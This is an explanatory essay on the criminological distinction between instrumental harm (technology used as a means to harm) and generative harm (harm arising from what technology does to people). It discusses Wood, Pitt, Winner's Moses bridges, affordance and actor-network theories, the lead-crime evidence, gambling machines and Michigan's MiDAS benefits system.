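# Instrumental and generative harm: what people do with technology and what technology does to people

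## What is the difference between harming with a technology and being harmed by one?

Instrumental harm and generative harm are terms from criminology for two ways a technology can contribute to harming people. Harm is instrumental when someone uses the technology as a means to it, and generative when it comes about through what the technology does to people. The criminologist Mark A. Wood proposed the distinction in *Rethinking how Technologies Harm* (2021) and has since developed it in further articles and a book.

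The same phone can be involved in both kinds of harm. Suppose a man uses his phone to send threats to a former partner, who then stops going out alone. He intended harm and used the phone to cause it. Suppose he also keeps the phone by his bed, checks it through the night, and after some months sleeps so badly that his work and health suffer. This harm came from habits he formed because the phone was within reach, not from anyone using it to keep him awake.

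### Harm, wrong and crime

Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, found that most articles on the harms of algorithms don't define harm, and that those that do usually borrow a definition from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. Feinberg defined harm as "the thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest". A person has an interest in anything whose condition leaves her better or worse off, such as her health, her freedom or a tolerable place to live. One bad night with the phone is what Feinberg would have called a hurt, an unhappy experience that barely sets back any interest, but months of bad nights that ruin a man's concentration are harm. Similarly, a rude message may only hurt, while a threat that keeps a woman indoors harms her by taking away part of her freedom.

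Other philosophers define harm in terms of wellbeing, where Feinberg used interests. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* begins with the idea that to harm someone is to affect her wellbeing for the worse. It then sets out the best-known way to make this precise, which is that an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Wingårdh (2026), who criticizes accounts of this type in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, calls them dominant. They give odd results when one harm prevents a bigger one. Suppose the threat keeps the woman at home on the evening her usual bus crashes. She would have been worse off without the threat, so on this account it did not harm her, which is hard to believe.

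A second difficulty matters more for generative harm. Diberardino and colleagues note that people sometimes adapt to a setback until they no longer feel it as one. A technology that changes what a person wants may also change what she would count as a loss, and then it is doubtful that she can judge whether she has been harmed. The rival accounts agree about lost sleep or a broken arm, and the definition "a setback to someone's wellbeing or interests" is precise enough for such cases.

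Harming people is different from wronging them, which means treating them unjustly. If an attacker's victim injures him in self-defence, he is harmed but nobody has wronged him. Diberardino and colleagues also give a workplace case, in which an automated system justifiably selects an employee for redundancy and the employee may lose a great deal without having a grievance. Some harm involves no wrongdoer at all. Feinberg accepted that an earthquake or a plague can cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense of the word, although in his vocabulary only human beings can "invade" an interest. The idea of generative harm depends on that ordinary sense, because a telephone can leave its owner worse off even though it cannot treat him unjustly. Whether the company that designed it has wronged him is a separate question, which depends on what the company knew and could have changed.

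Harm can also occur without a crime. In *Criminal obsessions* (Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, 2005), the sociologist Paddy Hillyard described a friend who broke her arm on a rough patch at an open-air ice rink. She later learned that five people had broken their arms there in the same week. Hillyard blamed overcrowding and poor upkeep, and expected the falls to go unnoticed in the accident statistics. Five street attacks causing the same injuries would have gone into the police figures and caused an uproar.

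### Means and effects

Two more terms make the contrast between the kinds of harm easier to state. An actor is a person or organisation that can form aims and act on them. The man who sends the threats is an actor, and so is the firm that made his phone. The phone is not. (Whether an AI system could be one is open to argument.)

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a given user. The psychologist James Gibson used the word for what an environment offers an animal, and Wood and Arpke-Wales describe in *Affordances* (2025) how criminologists adopted it. Affordances depend on the user, so a staircase offers a way up to someone who can walk but not to a wheelchair user. Objects can also afford actions their designers did not intend, as when someone uses a gun to hammer nails into drywall instead of to shoot.

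Instrumental harm works through affordances, the actions an object makes possible. An actor with an aim takes one of those actions, and the action does the harm. The phone lets the man reach his former partner at any hour and from any distance, and he takes advantage of that. An explanation of what happened will cover both his aim and what the phone allowed him to do.

Generative harm works through a technology's effects on people's bodies, habits, perceptions or wants. The sleepless man lost sleep by using his phone, but he was using it to read the news and answer messages. In other cases, the harm has little to do with use. Wood and Arpke-Wales give the example of lead in water pipes and paint dust. Long exposure in childhood can alter the brain, which may make a person more prone to physical violence. Knowing everything people can do with a pipe would not help explain this. They add that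 the same holds for discarded electronics that damage the environment and the animals living in it. They object that using affordance as a master concept draws attention to what actors can do with technologies and away from what technologies do to actors.

### Where the pair came from

Wood was writing against a habit of his own field, where research on cybercrime has mostly tried to explain why people use computers to hurt others and how to stop them. In *Beyond Cybercrime*, an editorial co-written with Wood, Gordon, McGovern and colleagues (2022) grant that this work is important, and they do not accuse all of it of treating technology as a neutral tool. They object, following Wood's 2021 article, that it covers only some of the harm to which technologies contribute. They give the example of social media platforms that shape who meets whom. A platform can help a group form around a harmful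 cause, and its members may then do their damage offline. This case falls outside cybercrime because the members did not use a computer to do the damage, even though the platform contributed to it.

Gordon and colleagues turned to zemiology to include such cases. Zemiology is the study of social harm, whether or not the law treats it as criminal. Hillyard coined the name from a Greek word for harm, and the 2004 collection *Beyond Criminology*, which he edited with others, launched the field. Part of its appeal came from numbers, such as Hillyard's comparison of the 853 homicides recorded in England and Wales in 2003/04 with an estimated 23,500 excess winter deaths. That comparison is a good argument for counting more than crime, but it does not help explain how a particular harm came about, and technology barely figures in it.

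Zemiology gave up the criminal law as its boundary and needs another, but Hillyard admitted that the founders' definition of social harm was "far from precise". Canning, Tombs and Raymen (2021), in *Zemiology and the Future*, discuss the worry that the field could become a catalogue of things its practitioners dislike. Canning, who studies asylum systems, replies that she hates airports and passport queues, but they do her no harm because she holds an Irish passport and travels mostly for work or leisure. People who lose months or years waiting at a border, apart from their families, do suffer harm. Feinberg drew much the same distinction between harms and hurts. It applies to telephones too, so a person's irritation with a device or disapproval of it is not evidence of generative harm.

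Zemiologists had looked mainly at economies and institutions and had written little about machines. In a 2021 article, Wood reviewed five criminological approaches to technology and offered a new one. It combined the instrumental/generative distinction with a second distinction, between technologies that work as designed and those that don't, to give four categories. In *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context*, Malik, Viljanen and colleagues (2022) paraphrase the first distinction by describing technologies as "means to harm" or "inducers of harms", and note that the two often overlap. They argue that Wood's scheme stays mostly at the level of one person and one device, whereas the harms that interest them arise in whole organisations and economies. This criticism fairly applies to the telephone example, which leaves out the employers who expect an answer at midnight and the companies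 that earn money whenever someone looks at the screen.

Wood's later work partly addresses it. *Analysing the multiple dimensions of predictive policing's techno-social harms* (Wood and Warren, 2023) extends the approach to institutions and whole societies. Wood's book *How Technologies Harm* (2025) keeps the original contrast, with one chapter called "Doing Harm with Things" and another called "Harms Beyond Use".

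### Who suffers the harm

The definition of generative harm is ambiguous about who is harmed. *Mapping technology-harm relations* (Wood, 2022), which divides generative harm into six kinds, describes it as a matter of relations with technology that are "harmful by virtue of what they do to actors". The natural reading is that those actors are themselves harmed, as the sleepless man is. But the words could also cover a technology that changes one person, who then hurts another. Suppose the sleepless man falls asleep at the wheel and hits a cyclist, breaking her leg. The phone acted on the driver, but the injured person is the cyclist, who never touched it.

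Wood's examples favour the broader reading. Wood and Arpke-Wales try to explain rates of violence in the lead pipe case, so the harm must include injuries to people whom the exposed children attack years later. In the 2022 article, Wood offers categories of generative harm to help readers understand gun violence and digital coercive control (the use of phones, trackers and similar devices to dominate a partner). In both, the main victim is usually someone other than the person holding the device. "Harm that comes about through what a technology does to people" therefore has to cover both the person the technology changes and anyone that person goes on to hurt.

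A drawback of the broader reading is that it includes many acts by a human perpetrator with a weapon, which also look instrumental. Wood and Warren add a distinction that helps a little, between harms that emerge from people's direct interactions with a technology and harms that emerge from the results of those interactions. The cyclist's injury seems to belong in the second group, but so does the driver's loss of his job after the crash, even though he owns the phone. A harm's distance from the device therefore doesn't establish who the victim is, and a clear description of a case identifies both whom the technology changed and who ended up worse off.

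### Some misreadings

"Generative" here has its older sense of bringing something about and is unrelated to generative AI, the systems that produce text, images and other material. Wood's article appeared in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT made that phrase common. A fraudster who has a chatbot write his letters is using generative AI to do instrumental harm, while a lead water pipe does generative harm without involving a computer.

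The distinction between instrumental and generative harm overlaps with the one between intended and accidental harm, but they are not the same. Instrumental harm is never a pure accident, because using a thing as a means requires an aim. (Gordon and colleagues define it more loosely at one point, as technology "used in a manner that harms", which would include a motorist who knocks someone down by mistake. The stricter definition excludes him because he was using the car to get to work.) The aim need not be malicious, however. A manager who uses software to carry out redundancies means people to lose their jobs but may wish them all well. Generative harm can also be deliberate. Suppose a company sets out to build a phone game its players cannot put down, knowing that many of them will lose sleep and money over it. The harm is still generative because it reaches the players through what the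 game does to them.

Both instrumental and generative harm can fall on users or outsiders. Children who drink from lead pipes may be users of the plumbing in a thin sense, but children who breathe in the dust of old lead paint suffer generative harm without using the paint at all. A conscript who breaks his own hand with a hammer to get out of the army suffers instrumental harm, even though he is the hammer's user.

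## Is technology just a neutral tool?

Many people would reject the idea of generative harm because they think a tool is neutral and only its user does good or harm. Philosophers call this view the neutrality thesis. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, writes in *On Guns and other Devices* that most people believe it, and illustrates it with the American gun lobby's slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people". Few philosophers have defended it in print, though Heyndels (2023) names one clear exception, the American philosopher Joseph Pitt.

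Pitt (2014) argues in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* that people have values because they prefer some states of affairs to others and act on those preferences. A gun has no preferences, so it has no values, and it has no aims either. A kitchen knife is the same piece of steel whether a cook slices onions with it or a burglar threatens the cook with it. The moral difference lies in what the cook and the burglar are trying to do.

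An obvious objection is that designers put their own values into the things they make. Pitt answers that engineers, investors, officials and others influence a design, and they often want different things. If each of them left a value in the object, it would contain so many that calling it value-laden would tell us little about it. He also challenges his opponents to show where the value is in the object. The drawings of a bridge show heights and widths, and a height is not a value, whatever the engineer hoped to achieve by choosing it.

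This position is more careful than the slogan. Someone who holds it can still criticize the engineer for choosing that height, and can accept that the bridge affects the people who live near it.

### Moses's bridges

The best-known argument that technology is not neutral comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he argued that an artefact can settle a political question, such as who may go where, and keep it settled long after the people who decided it have gone. His main example was the work of Robert Moses, the official who built many of New York's roads, parks and bridges between the 1920s and the 1970s. About two hundred overpasses on Long Island are unusually low, some only nine feet above the kerb. According to Winner, Moses chose the height to keep buses off his parkways, so that poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, would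 have trouble reaching Jones Beach, the public park he had built on the shore.

Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges went back to the biography and found that the story rested on two conversations. The speakers were Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who said Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses, and Lee Koppelman, a planner who had measured one of the bridges with a yardstick and inferred the motive. Joerges doubted the story mainly because American parkways generally excluded buses, trucks and other commercial vehicles, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep buses out, and because people could also reach Long Island's beaches by ordinary roads.

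Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, shared these doubts until 2017, when he compared the clearances of 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 bridges on other parkways of the time. Moses's were substantially lower, History News Network reports. Four of Moses's bridges had clearances under eight feet, compared with only one on the three Westchester County parkways he had taken as his model. Campanella concluded that Shapiro had probably told the truth.

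The measurements count against Joerges, because a ban that covered every parkway cannot explain why one man's bridges were lower than the rest. But they do not prove the motive. Joerges points out that Moses fitted each bridge to its landscape, and he reports engineers' view that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal for little benefit. The ban also limited the harm the bridges could do. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* notes that Campanella agrees all the early parkways excluded commercial traffic, so while the ban held, buses could not have used the parkways even with higher bridges. The bridges would have mattered if a later government had voted to lift the ban, because it would still have had to rebuild them to let buses through.

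Philosophers still discuss the case. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), for instance, move from the bridges to the algorithms that run social media. But even if every detail of the story is true, it is weak evidence against Pitt. Moses would have used the bridges to achieve his aim, which is instrumental harm by a powerful user, and Pitt could say that the prejudice was entirely Moses's.

The tomato harvester in Winner's essay is a harder case for Pitt. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against farm workers. The people who built and bought the machine only wanted to pick tomatoes more cheaply,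 but it changed who could make a living from them. If "politics" means the distribution of power and livelihoods, the harvester affected politics without embodying anyone's hostile values.

### What a scan does to a choice

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies help to form people's aims. This challenges another part of the neutralist's view, that people already have aims and pick up tools to pursue them. Verbeek uses the term "mediation" for the way a technology shapes what its users perceive, want and do.

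His best-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan shows the foetus on a screen, apart from the woman carrying it, and lets a doctor compare its measurements with a norm, so the foetus becomes a possible patient. If the scan shows a likely abnormality, the parents have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy, which parents a few generations earlier could not have faced at that stage. Parents who decline the scan are now making a decision too. The scan creates these decisions even if its inventors' views on abortion had no effect on the design.

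Pitt could reply that all the values still belong to the parents. That seems right, but it does not refute Verbeek's point. Explaining why these parents are weighing these options requires mentioning the scanner, and saying that the scanner has no values does not help explain it. Similarly, criminologists who explain violence by starting from a perpetrator's intention and treating the device as his means of carrying it out may miss the device's part in forming that intention.

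### Tools as extensions

Elias (2025) reviews several theories of technology and reports Wood's objections to them in the doctoral thesis *Critical Criminology, Zemiology, and Surveillance Capitalism*. The simplest theory is extension theory, which holds that tools enlarge what a person can do. A hammer adds force to an arm, and a telephone lets a voice carry across a country. Elias finds that most criminological research on violence involving technology relies on this idea, usually without stating it.

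Extension theory explains the reach and scale of harm well. A swindler who could once visit ten houses in a day can now write to ten thousand people in a morning. Like the man who sent threats by phone, he already intended harm, and the device made it easier to carry out.

The theory does not help explain cases where the aim is harmless or the device alters the person. The man who loses sleep over his phone has extended his reach, since he can read the news in bed, but that does not explain why he cannot stop. In *Inviting, Affording and Translating Harm*, Wood, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) object, in a passage that Elias quotes, that on this theory technologies "never act upon humans in any way". A defender could reply that extensions change people over time, as when drivers move far from the shops and then cannot manage without a car. This is true, but it describes an effect on drivers,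 and the theory was only about what drivers can do.

### What objects permit and what they invite

Affordance theory focuses more closely on the object, but it doesn't attribute everything to the object or to the user, because an affordance depends on both. Wood and Arpke-Wales regard this as the theory's main attraction, since it avoids both technological determinism (the view that technology dictates what people do) and the opposite view that only social causes matter.

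Supporters of the concept of affordances disagree about what it includes, such as whether an affordance exists when nobody notices it. The psychologist Claire Michaels holds that it does, because affordances belong to objects and surroundings, not minds. A door that looks locked but isn't still offers a way out. The designer Donald Norman accepts such real affordances but distinguishes them from perceived ones, the actions a user believes are available. Perceived affordances matter more to someone trying to escape a fire. Other writers add imagined affordances, the expectations that users bring with them. For example, TikTok's features resemble those of other social media platforms, but its users tend to think of it as a place to feel good, which affects how they approach it.

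Another dispute is over whether everything an object brings about counts as an affordance. Michaels restricts the term to actions, and Wood and Arpke-Wales agree, since a word that covered every effect would explain very little. Their example is the "personal safety" app, which affords a woman the ability to share her location with friends as she walks home. Any reduction in her risk of attack would not be an affordance, and the app may not reduce that risk at all. It could even do harm by encouraging the myth that women are responsible for preventing rape.

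The most useful distinction for the study of harm is between what an object permits and what it invites. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus separated the fact that an object allows an action from the pull towards that action that a person may feel in a particular situation. A Phillips screwdriver always permits stabbing. Hardly anyone would think of this at a workbench, but in a fight someone may suddenly see its sharp tip as a weapon, though its designers never intended this. *Inviting, Affording and Translating Harm* makes this invitation central to its account of violence.

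Designs also vary in how strongly they invite an action. *Theorizing Affordances From Request to Refuse* replaces the question of whether an artefact affords an action with a scale on which artefacts "request, demand, allow, encourage, discourage, and refuse" actions. These verbs are metaphors for how strongly a design pushes its users toward or away from an action. A website that lets people post without an account allows anonymous abuse, one that hides the anonymous option three menus down discourages it, and one without the option refuses it. Where a design falls on the scale also depends on whether the user notices the option, has the skill to use it, and has the support of custom and the rules in using it.

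Designs can fail people as well as tempt them. A fingerprint lock keeps out anyone whose prints are not on file. The philosopher Dylan Wittkower also describes objects that people can use only by misidentifying themselves. Wood and Arpke-Wales give the example of a form that offers only "male" and "female", which may force a non-binary person to give a false answer to get a service. The theory can therefore explain some harm to people who never meant to harm anyone.

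In 2021, Wood complained, in words that Elias quotes, that in affordance theory's analyses technology "is acted on, rather than shaping the behaviour of its users". This seems too sweeping for analyses that include invitations, because the pull of the screwdriver in the fight is an effect on the person holding it. The complaint is stronger against analyses that consider only what objects permit, and for harm that does not arise from anyone's choice of action, such as lead poisoning. Wood and Arpke-Wales add the case of a rumour spreading across a social media platform. Every user who passes it on uses the share button, but none of them set out to produce the pattern of spread, so a list of what the button affords cannot explain that pattern.

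### When people and things act together

Actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour helped to found, gives technology a much larger role. It treats both people and objects as "actants", meaning anything that makes a difference to what happens, and traces actions to the network that connects them. Brey (2005) describes the theory as a hybrid of two older views, one that artefacts have their own properties and can straightforwardly have agency, and the other that they have only the properties and agency people attribute to them.

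Joerges quotes Latour's remark that doors with automatic closers discriminate against very small and very old people, and against anyone carrying packages, such as furniture movers. This effect depends on the person's circumstances as well as the closer. A mover has trouble with the door because he has a box in his arms and a job that requires him to bring boxes through, and a millionaire carrying a box would have the same trouble. Latour makes a similar point about killing with his example of a man with a gun.

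This theory can explain harm that no single person intended and no single object could have produced. It gives researchers a reason to study the closer, the box and the delivery schedule together. Elias notes that it is appealing for work on domestic and sexual violence because it helps show that a device is more than a tool in the perpetrator's hand.

Actor-network theory makes it hard to tell what the door closer contributed to an accident. If the mover falls and breaks his wrist, the building's owner could fit a weaker spring, the employer could send two men, or the mover could make more trips with smaller boxes. To choose, they need to know which change would have prevented the fall. Elias, who takes up this objection, argues that the theory merges the different ways technology shapes behaviour into one kind of relation, and so cannot isolate the technology's own causal contribution.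 She quotes Latour acknowledging that it leaves a "major source of uncertainty about the origin of action".

Latour considered this uncertainty a virtue, because it stops researchers from deciding in advance who or what was responsible. He could also say that separate shares don't exist, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its length and how much from its width. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to assign forty per cent of the fall to the spring. But we can still ask how the area would change if the rectangle were narrower. The instrumental/generative distinction depends only on questions of this kind, about what would have happened if the technology or its user had been different.

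### Four ways of relating to a technology

Wood builds mainly on postphenomenology, which Verbeek also uses. Phenomenology is the philosophical study of experience as people live it, and some of its classic authors saw modern technology as a threat to that experience. The American philosopher Don Ihde, who founded postphenomenology, treated technology as an ordinary part of life and described the different relations people have with it.

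Ihde distinguished four relations between people and technology. In an embodiment relation, a person perceives the world through the technology and soon forgets it, as with glasses. In a hermeneutic relation, she looks at the technology and interprets what it shows, as with the number on a thermometer. In an alterity relation, she deals with the technology as something separate from herself, almost as if it were another being. In a background relation, the technology shapes her surroundings while she pays it no attention, as a heating system does until it breaks down. A phone can be part of all four relations in one evening. Its owner hears a friend's voice through it, reads the battery level, talks to the voice assistant, and then forgets about the phone in her pocket while it keeps reporting her location.

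The background relation is especially important for harm because extension theory and affordance theory, which both start with someone doing something with an object, have little room for it. Gordon and colleagues make a related criticism of the word "cyberspace", which suggests that people encounter computers by going online. Computers also affect people who are not looking at a screen and may not know that a computer is involved.

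Postphenomenology can therefore describe what happened to the sleepless man better than rival theories can. While the phone lay on the bedside table, waking at two in the morning became an opportunity to check it. His wish to read messages at that hour came from living with the phone, rather than existing first and leading him to find a tool for it.

An account of mediation like this one needs a separate idea of what counts as harm, because glasses mediate their wearer's experience as thoroughly as a phone does, and they do him good. The story about the phone may also be false. An anxious man might have woken at two anyway and reached for a book, and only a comparison with nights when the phone is in another room would show how much it contributed. Elias also criticizes postphenomenologists for using "technology" as an umbrella term and being vague about which technologies they mean.

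The opposite danger is attributing too much power to technology. Elias finds this in Shoshana Zuboff's work on surveillance capitalism, the business of collecting data about people's behaviour to predict and alter it. In Elias's reading, Zuboff reverses extension theory by putting the technology in control of the user, which makes it hard to explain how anyone resists, as many people do by putting the phone in another room.

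### Effects without values

The neutralist's best answer to all these theories is that a thing can affect people without having values. Asbestos has no values, but it scars the lungs of people who breathe it in. Pitt can say the same about the tomato harvester, the scanner and the phone. He can even accept much of what critics say about guns, since an object without values could still change people's habits. Santa Clara University's *Time to Re-think a Bad Slogan*, for example, grants that people do the killing, but argues that guns "can habituate people to killing", because having a thing can change how its owner is inclined to act.

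The answer is sound, but it implies that generative harm exists. If asbestos can damage people without valuing anything, so can a phone, and Pitt has denied only that the phone is to blame. Generative harm requires only that a technology has dispositions, meaning tendencies to affect people in certain ways, as glass tends to break when someone drops it. The publisher's description of Wood's 2025 book goes further and calls technologies "laden with values and dispositions", although it denies that they are intrinsically harmful. Pitt would reject the values but could accept the dispositions, which would be enough to preserve the distinction between instrumental and generative harm.

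Generative harm does contradict a bolder version of the neutrality thesis. In *The Ethics of Technology*, Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) examine the philosopher David Morrow's dispute with Pitt. Morrow took the thesis to mean roughly that a new technology can do more harm than good only if its users want something they should be condemned for wanting, and he argued that this is false. Suppose every boat in a bay acquires sonar. Each crew wants only a decent catch, but within ten years there are no fish left. Technologies can also make it easier to take a small pleasure now that leads to greater harm later, which is roughly what happens when someone reads the news at two in the morning.

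The gun slogan is persuasive partly because it treats these two versions as one. Guns have no aims, but the number of guns may still affect the number of deaths, and whether it does is a question for statistics. The philosopher John Danaher, in an essay for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), observes that the neutrality thesis appeals to engineers because it seems to absolve them of responsibility for what their inventions do. Pitt's argument does not absolve them, because a company can know both that its phone has no values and that the phone is keeping people awake.

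## How can a technology harm people when nobody uses it to harm them?

A lead pipe, a staircase and a slot machine can each harm people in different ways, even when nobody is trying to harm them. Wood's 2022 article sorted these ways into six kinds of generative harm. Elias, whose thesis reports the article in detail, explains that some of the six involve using the technology and others do not. Only one of the six, harm translation, starts from someone who already has a harmful aim, which puts it close to instrumental harm.

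### Wells, doors and keyboards

Ambient harm comes from technologies that people are not attending to and may not know about. The concept rests on Ihde's background relation. These technologies harm people by changing the air, water or soil where they live. Suppose a city's discarded phones end up in a dump uphill from a village, and metals from them reach the village well. The villagers fall ill, though none of them ever owned one of the phones. Elias notes that Wood's examples mostly fall within green criminology, the study of harm to the environment, where the people who suffer from a technology are often not its users.

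Alterity harm is harder to miss, because someone encounters the technology as a separate thing that hurts her. Wood's example, in Elias's account, is stubbing a foot on a piece of furniture. Malfunctioning machines also belong here, such as a garage door that comes down on someone walking under it. The category is very wide, since a boulder can break a toe as well as a table can, and an ordinary stubbed toe is a hurt in Feinberg's sense, too minor to be a harm. The garage door is a better case for studying technology, because someone could have tested the sensor that failed.

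Exclusion harm comes from designs that keep some people out. A staircase keeps a wheelchair user from an upstairs clinic, and Elias points to feminist research on digital spaces that exclude women, queer people and racial minorities. The staircase harms the wheelchair user by comparison with a building that has a lift, not by injuring her. But if nobody had built the clinic, she would have had no treatment there either. A claim of exclusion harm therefore depends on what the designer should have provided, which is partly a judgement about fairness. We can say that a polluted well harms people without making that judgement.

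People may also never find out what they have missed. In *Faceless harms*, Wood uses that name for injuries to a person's lifetime wellbeing that she never consciously experiences, and gives algorithmic sorting as one source. Suppose a letting agency's software ranks applicants and puts a woman near the bottom, so that she never hears about flats she could have afforded. If harm is a setback to someone's interests, she has been harmed, but she cannot complain or join with others in the same position because she doesn't know it happened.

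Interface harm is an unintended by-product of using a technology on purpose. For example, a typist might use a keyboard as intended for ten years and end up with wrists that hurt all day. Elias suggests that the category could also cover the depression, anxiety and eating disorders that researchers have linked to digital technology. The evidence that technology causes the harm is weaker in these cases, because unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online, which would also produce a correlation.

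### Wants that were not there before

Wood coined the word "zemiosis" for when a technology gives rise to a harmful want or aim that its user did not have before. He combined "semiosis", the process by which signs come to mean something, with "zemia", the Greek word behind "zemiology".

Suppose a woman takes up running to get fit and buys a watch that counts how many days in a row she has run. After ten months, she runs on a swollen ankle to keep the count going and tears a ligament. She acquired this new aim by living with the watch, and it led to her injury. If the watch had only given her a rash, that would have been interface harm.

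According to Elias, Wood thinks technologies can persuade, seduce or force people into such aims. The watch might display a message about the benefits of daily exercise, which is persuasion, or a row of gold stars, which is closer to seduction. An employer could force the aim on the runner by tying a bonus to the count. Wood adds that such a want may build slowly, as habits form around a technology, and that the user may never notice it.

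The new aim can also be to hurt other people. Gordon and colleagues describe Angus Lindsay's research on forums for incels, men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Many of these men believe that attractiveness determines everyone's place in society, a belief that normalizes violence against women. A man who joins to talk about being lonely may develop a hatred he didn't have before. But other members do most of the persuading, and they might have done it in person. The forum's own contribution is what it adds to their influence, for example by letting a few hundred such men find each other across a continent.

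Zemiosis is therefore easier to allege than to prove. The want has to be new and one that the person would not have acquired anyway. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that collected Facebook users' data without their explicit consent, claimed to have 5,000 data points on 230 million Americans and to be able to manipulate voters with them. Some accounts at the time credited it with changing the outcome of an election. Malik and colleagues counter with an analysis by David Sumpter, who estimated that the company's predictions were around 60 per cent accurate and thought it had changed few votes, if any. The company had a commercial reason to exaggerate its power over people's wants, and critics who believed its sales pitch repeated the exaggeration.

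### Lead and crime

The evidence is better for one case of ambient harm, the lead in pipes and paint. As evidence of its link with violence, Wood and Arpke-Wales cite *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis* (Higney, Hanley and Moro, 2022), a meta-analysis that pooled 542 estimates from 24 earlier studies. According to its online appendices, the studies used a range of methods, and many tracked the same people over time.

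A simple average of published results would probably be too high, because journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. Small studies give imprecise estimates, so some find a large effect by chance and others find none, and those that find a large effect are more likely to be published. Researchers can look for this publication bias by checking whether the least precise studies report the largest effects, and can then estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found. Higney and colleagues found signs of the bias in a range of tests, then ran more than a million versions of their analysis, correcting for the bias and for differences between the studies.

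The average effect that remained was a partial correlation of 0.16. A partial correlation measures how closely two things vary together after researchers have allowed for other factors, such as income. It ranges from -1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Squaring 0.16 shows that variation in lead is associated with a little under 3 per cent of the variation in crime that those other factors don't explain.

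A small effect can still matter when it affects millions of children. Discover's *what research says about the lead crime hypothesis* reports that researchers estimated the reduction in lead pollution accounted for 7 to 28 per cent of the fall in homicide in the United States. Even by the highest estimate, most of the fall had other causes.

Estimates of lead's effect on crime also face a problem economists call endogeneity, because lead was often worst in poor neighbourhoods, where crime might have been high without it. Marginal Revolution's *Does reducing lead exposure limit crime?* (2022) quotes a different draft of the meta-analysis, with 529 estimates, in which the average effect was close to zero among high-quality studies that dealt with this problem. *Life Unleaded* (Higney, 2023), a doctoral thesis, includes the version with 542 estimates and again concludes that the literature overstates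 the effect of lead.

Talayero, Robbins and colleagues (2023), in *The association between lead exposure and crime*, note that earlier research had linked lead exposure to crime in whole populations, but nobody had systematically reviewed the studies of individuals. This matters because crime could fall after a country removes lead from petrol even if the exposed children were not the ones committing the crimes. Studies that track the same people from childhood are better evidence on this point.

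Lead probably contributes to violent crime, but much less than the strongest supporters of that theory have thought. Nobody could attribute a particular assault to lead, because its effect on crime appears only when researchers compare many people. The injury to a child's brain is easier to establish, and it is harm even if the child never becomes violent. This injury differs from zemiosis because lead affects a child without meaning anything to him. It may weaken his self-control without giving him any particular aim.

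### Working as designed

Wood's 2021 article divides both instrumental and generative harm by whether the technology was working as its designers intended, which gives four categories. Borrowing from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, he used "utility" for cases where it was and "technicity" for cases where it was not.

| | Working as designed | Not working as designed |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental harm | A robber shoots a guard with a pistol | A man in a fight stabs someone with a screwdriver |
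| Generative harm | A gambling machine keeps a player in her seat until her savings are gone | A power cut stops a patient's breathing machine |

Although the screwdriver works perfectly, it belongs in the right-hand column because, as Elias explains, that column includes both breakdowns and uses that conflict with the designers' intentions. Wood and Arpke-Wales mention a similar case online, in which people used Twitter's targeted advertising tools to abuse transgender people.

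Gambling machines are a clear example of a technology that does generative harm by working well. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, whose work Elias cites, studied regular players in Las Vegas and found that many no longer played to win. They wanted to stay in an absorbed state they called the zone, and they valued a win mainly because it paid for more play. This is also zemiosis, because the wish to stay is new for someone who first sat down to pass an hour.

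Elias writes that designers can be seen as intending the addiction, since it keeps people playing. A manufacturer might answer that it intends long sessions and merely foresees that some players will ruin themselves. This distinction could affect how much blame the manufacturer deserves, but the machine stays in the same cell of the table because it works as its makers wanted. Wood also puts some unintended harm in this cell. His example is social media that fosters people's desire to keep presenting themselves to an audience.

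Wood calls generative harm from technologies that fail "the glitch, the bug and the blackout". Elias suggests that electronic waste may belong in this category if the designers did not foresee it, but the designers of many devices seem to have foreseen it. Gordon and colleagues summarize research by Laura Bedford and others that lists inbuilt obsolescence among the environmental harms of digital technology. A firm that builds a phone to last three years knows that its customers will throw it away, so a phone dumped after three years has lasted as long as its designers expected.

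### Whose design?

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, is hard to categorize. Michigan began using it in October 2013 to review claims for unemployment insurance. Malik and colleagues report that it replaced a 30-year-old mainframe and 400 employees who had reviewed claims and investigated discrepancies. MiDAS denied claims at a rate 13 per cent higher than the manual system had, and it classified twice as many as fraudulent. In 2015 the state took back a record 56.9 million dollars.

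An estimated 85 per cent of the people whom the system labelled as fraudsters had committed no fraud. The state seized tax refunds and took money from wages to recover benefits to which people had been entitled. Many borrowed money to pay the fines, and some lost their homes. Fewer people appealed than researchers expected because the procedure was confusing, but the staff who heard appeals still had too many cases. The agency eventually restored human review of fraud cases.

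Malik and colleagues count MiDAS as an example of technicity, meaning that it was not working as designed. This is right if it was designed to meet the official goal of more accurate and efficient service. But other people's intentions also shaped the system. Private vendors built it, and their code may have done exactly what the contract required. The state government wanted to close a budget deficit, and it was paying in large part for decisions made without clerks. Claimants who sued alleged that no human reviewed the decisions and that the system was rigged to find fraud without enough evidence. If they were right about the rigging, the system produced many of its false findings by design.

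Pitt used the variety of people behind any design to argue that objects do not contain values. The same variety makes it doubtful that a large system has one intended function. MiDAS failed to judge claims accurately, but it succeeded in collecting money for about two years. Whether it worked as designed therefore depends on whose design is in question and what they wanted from it.

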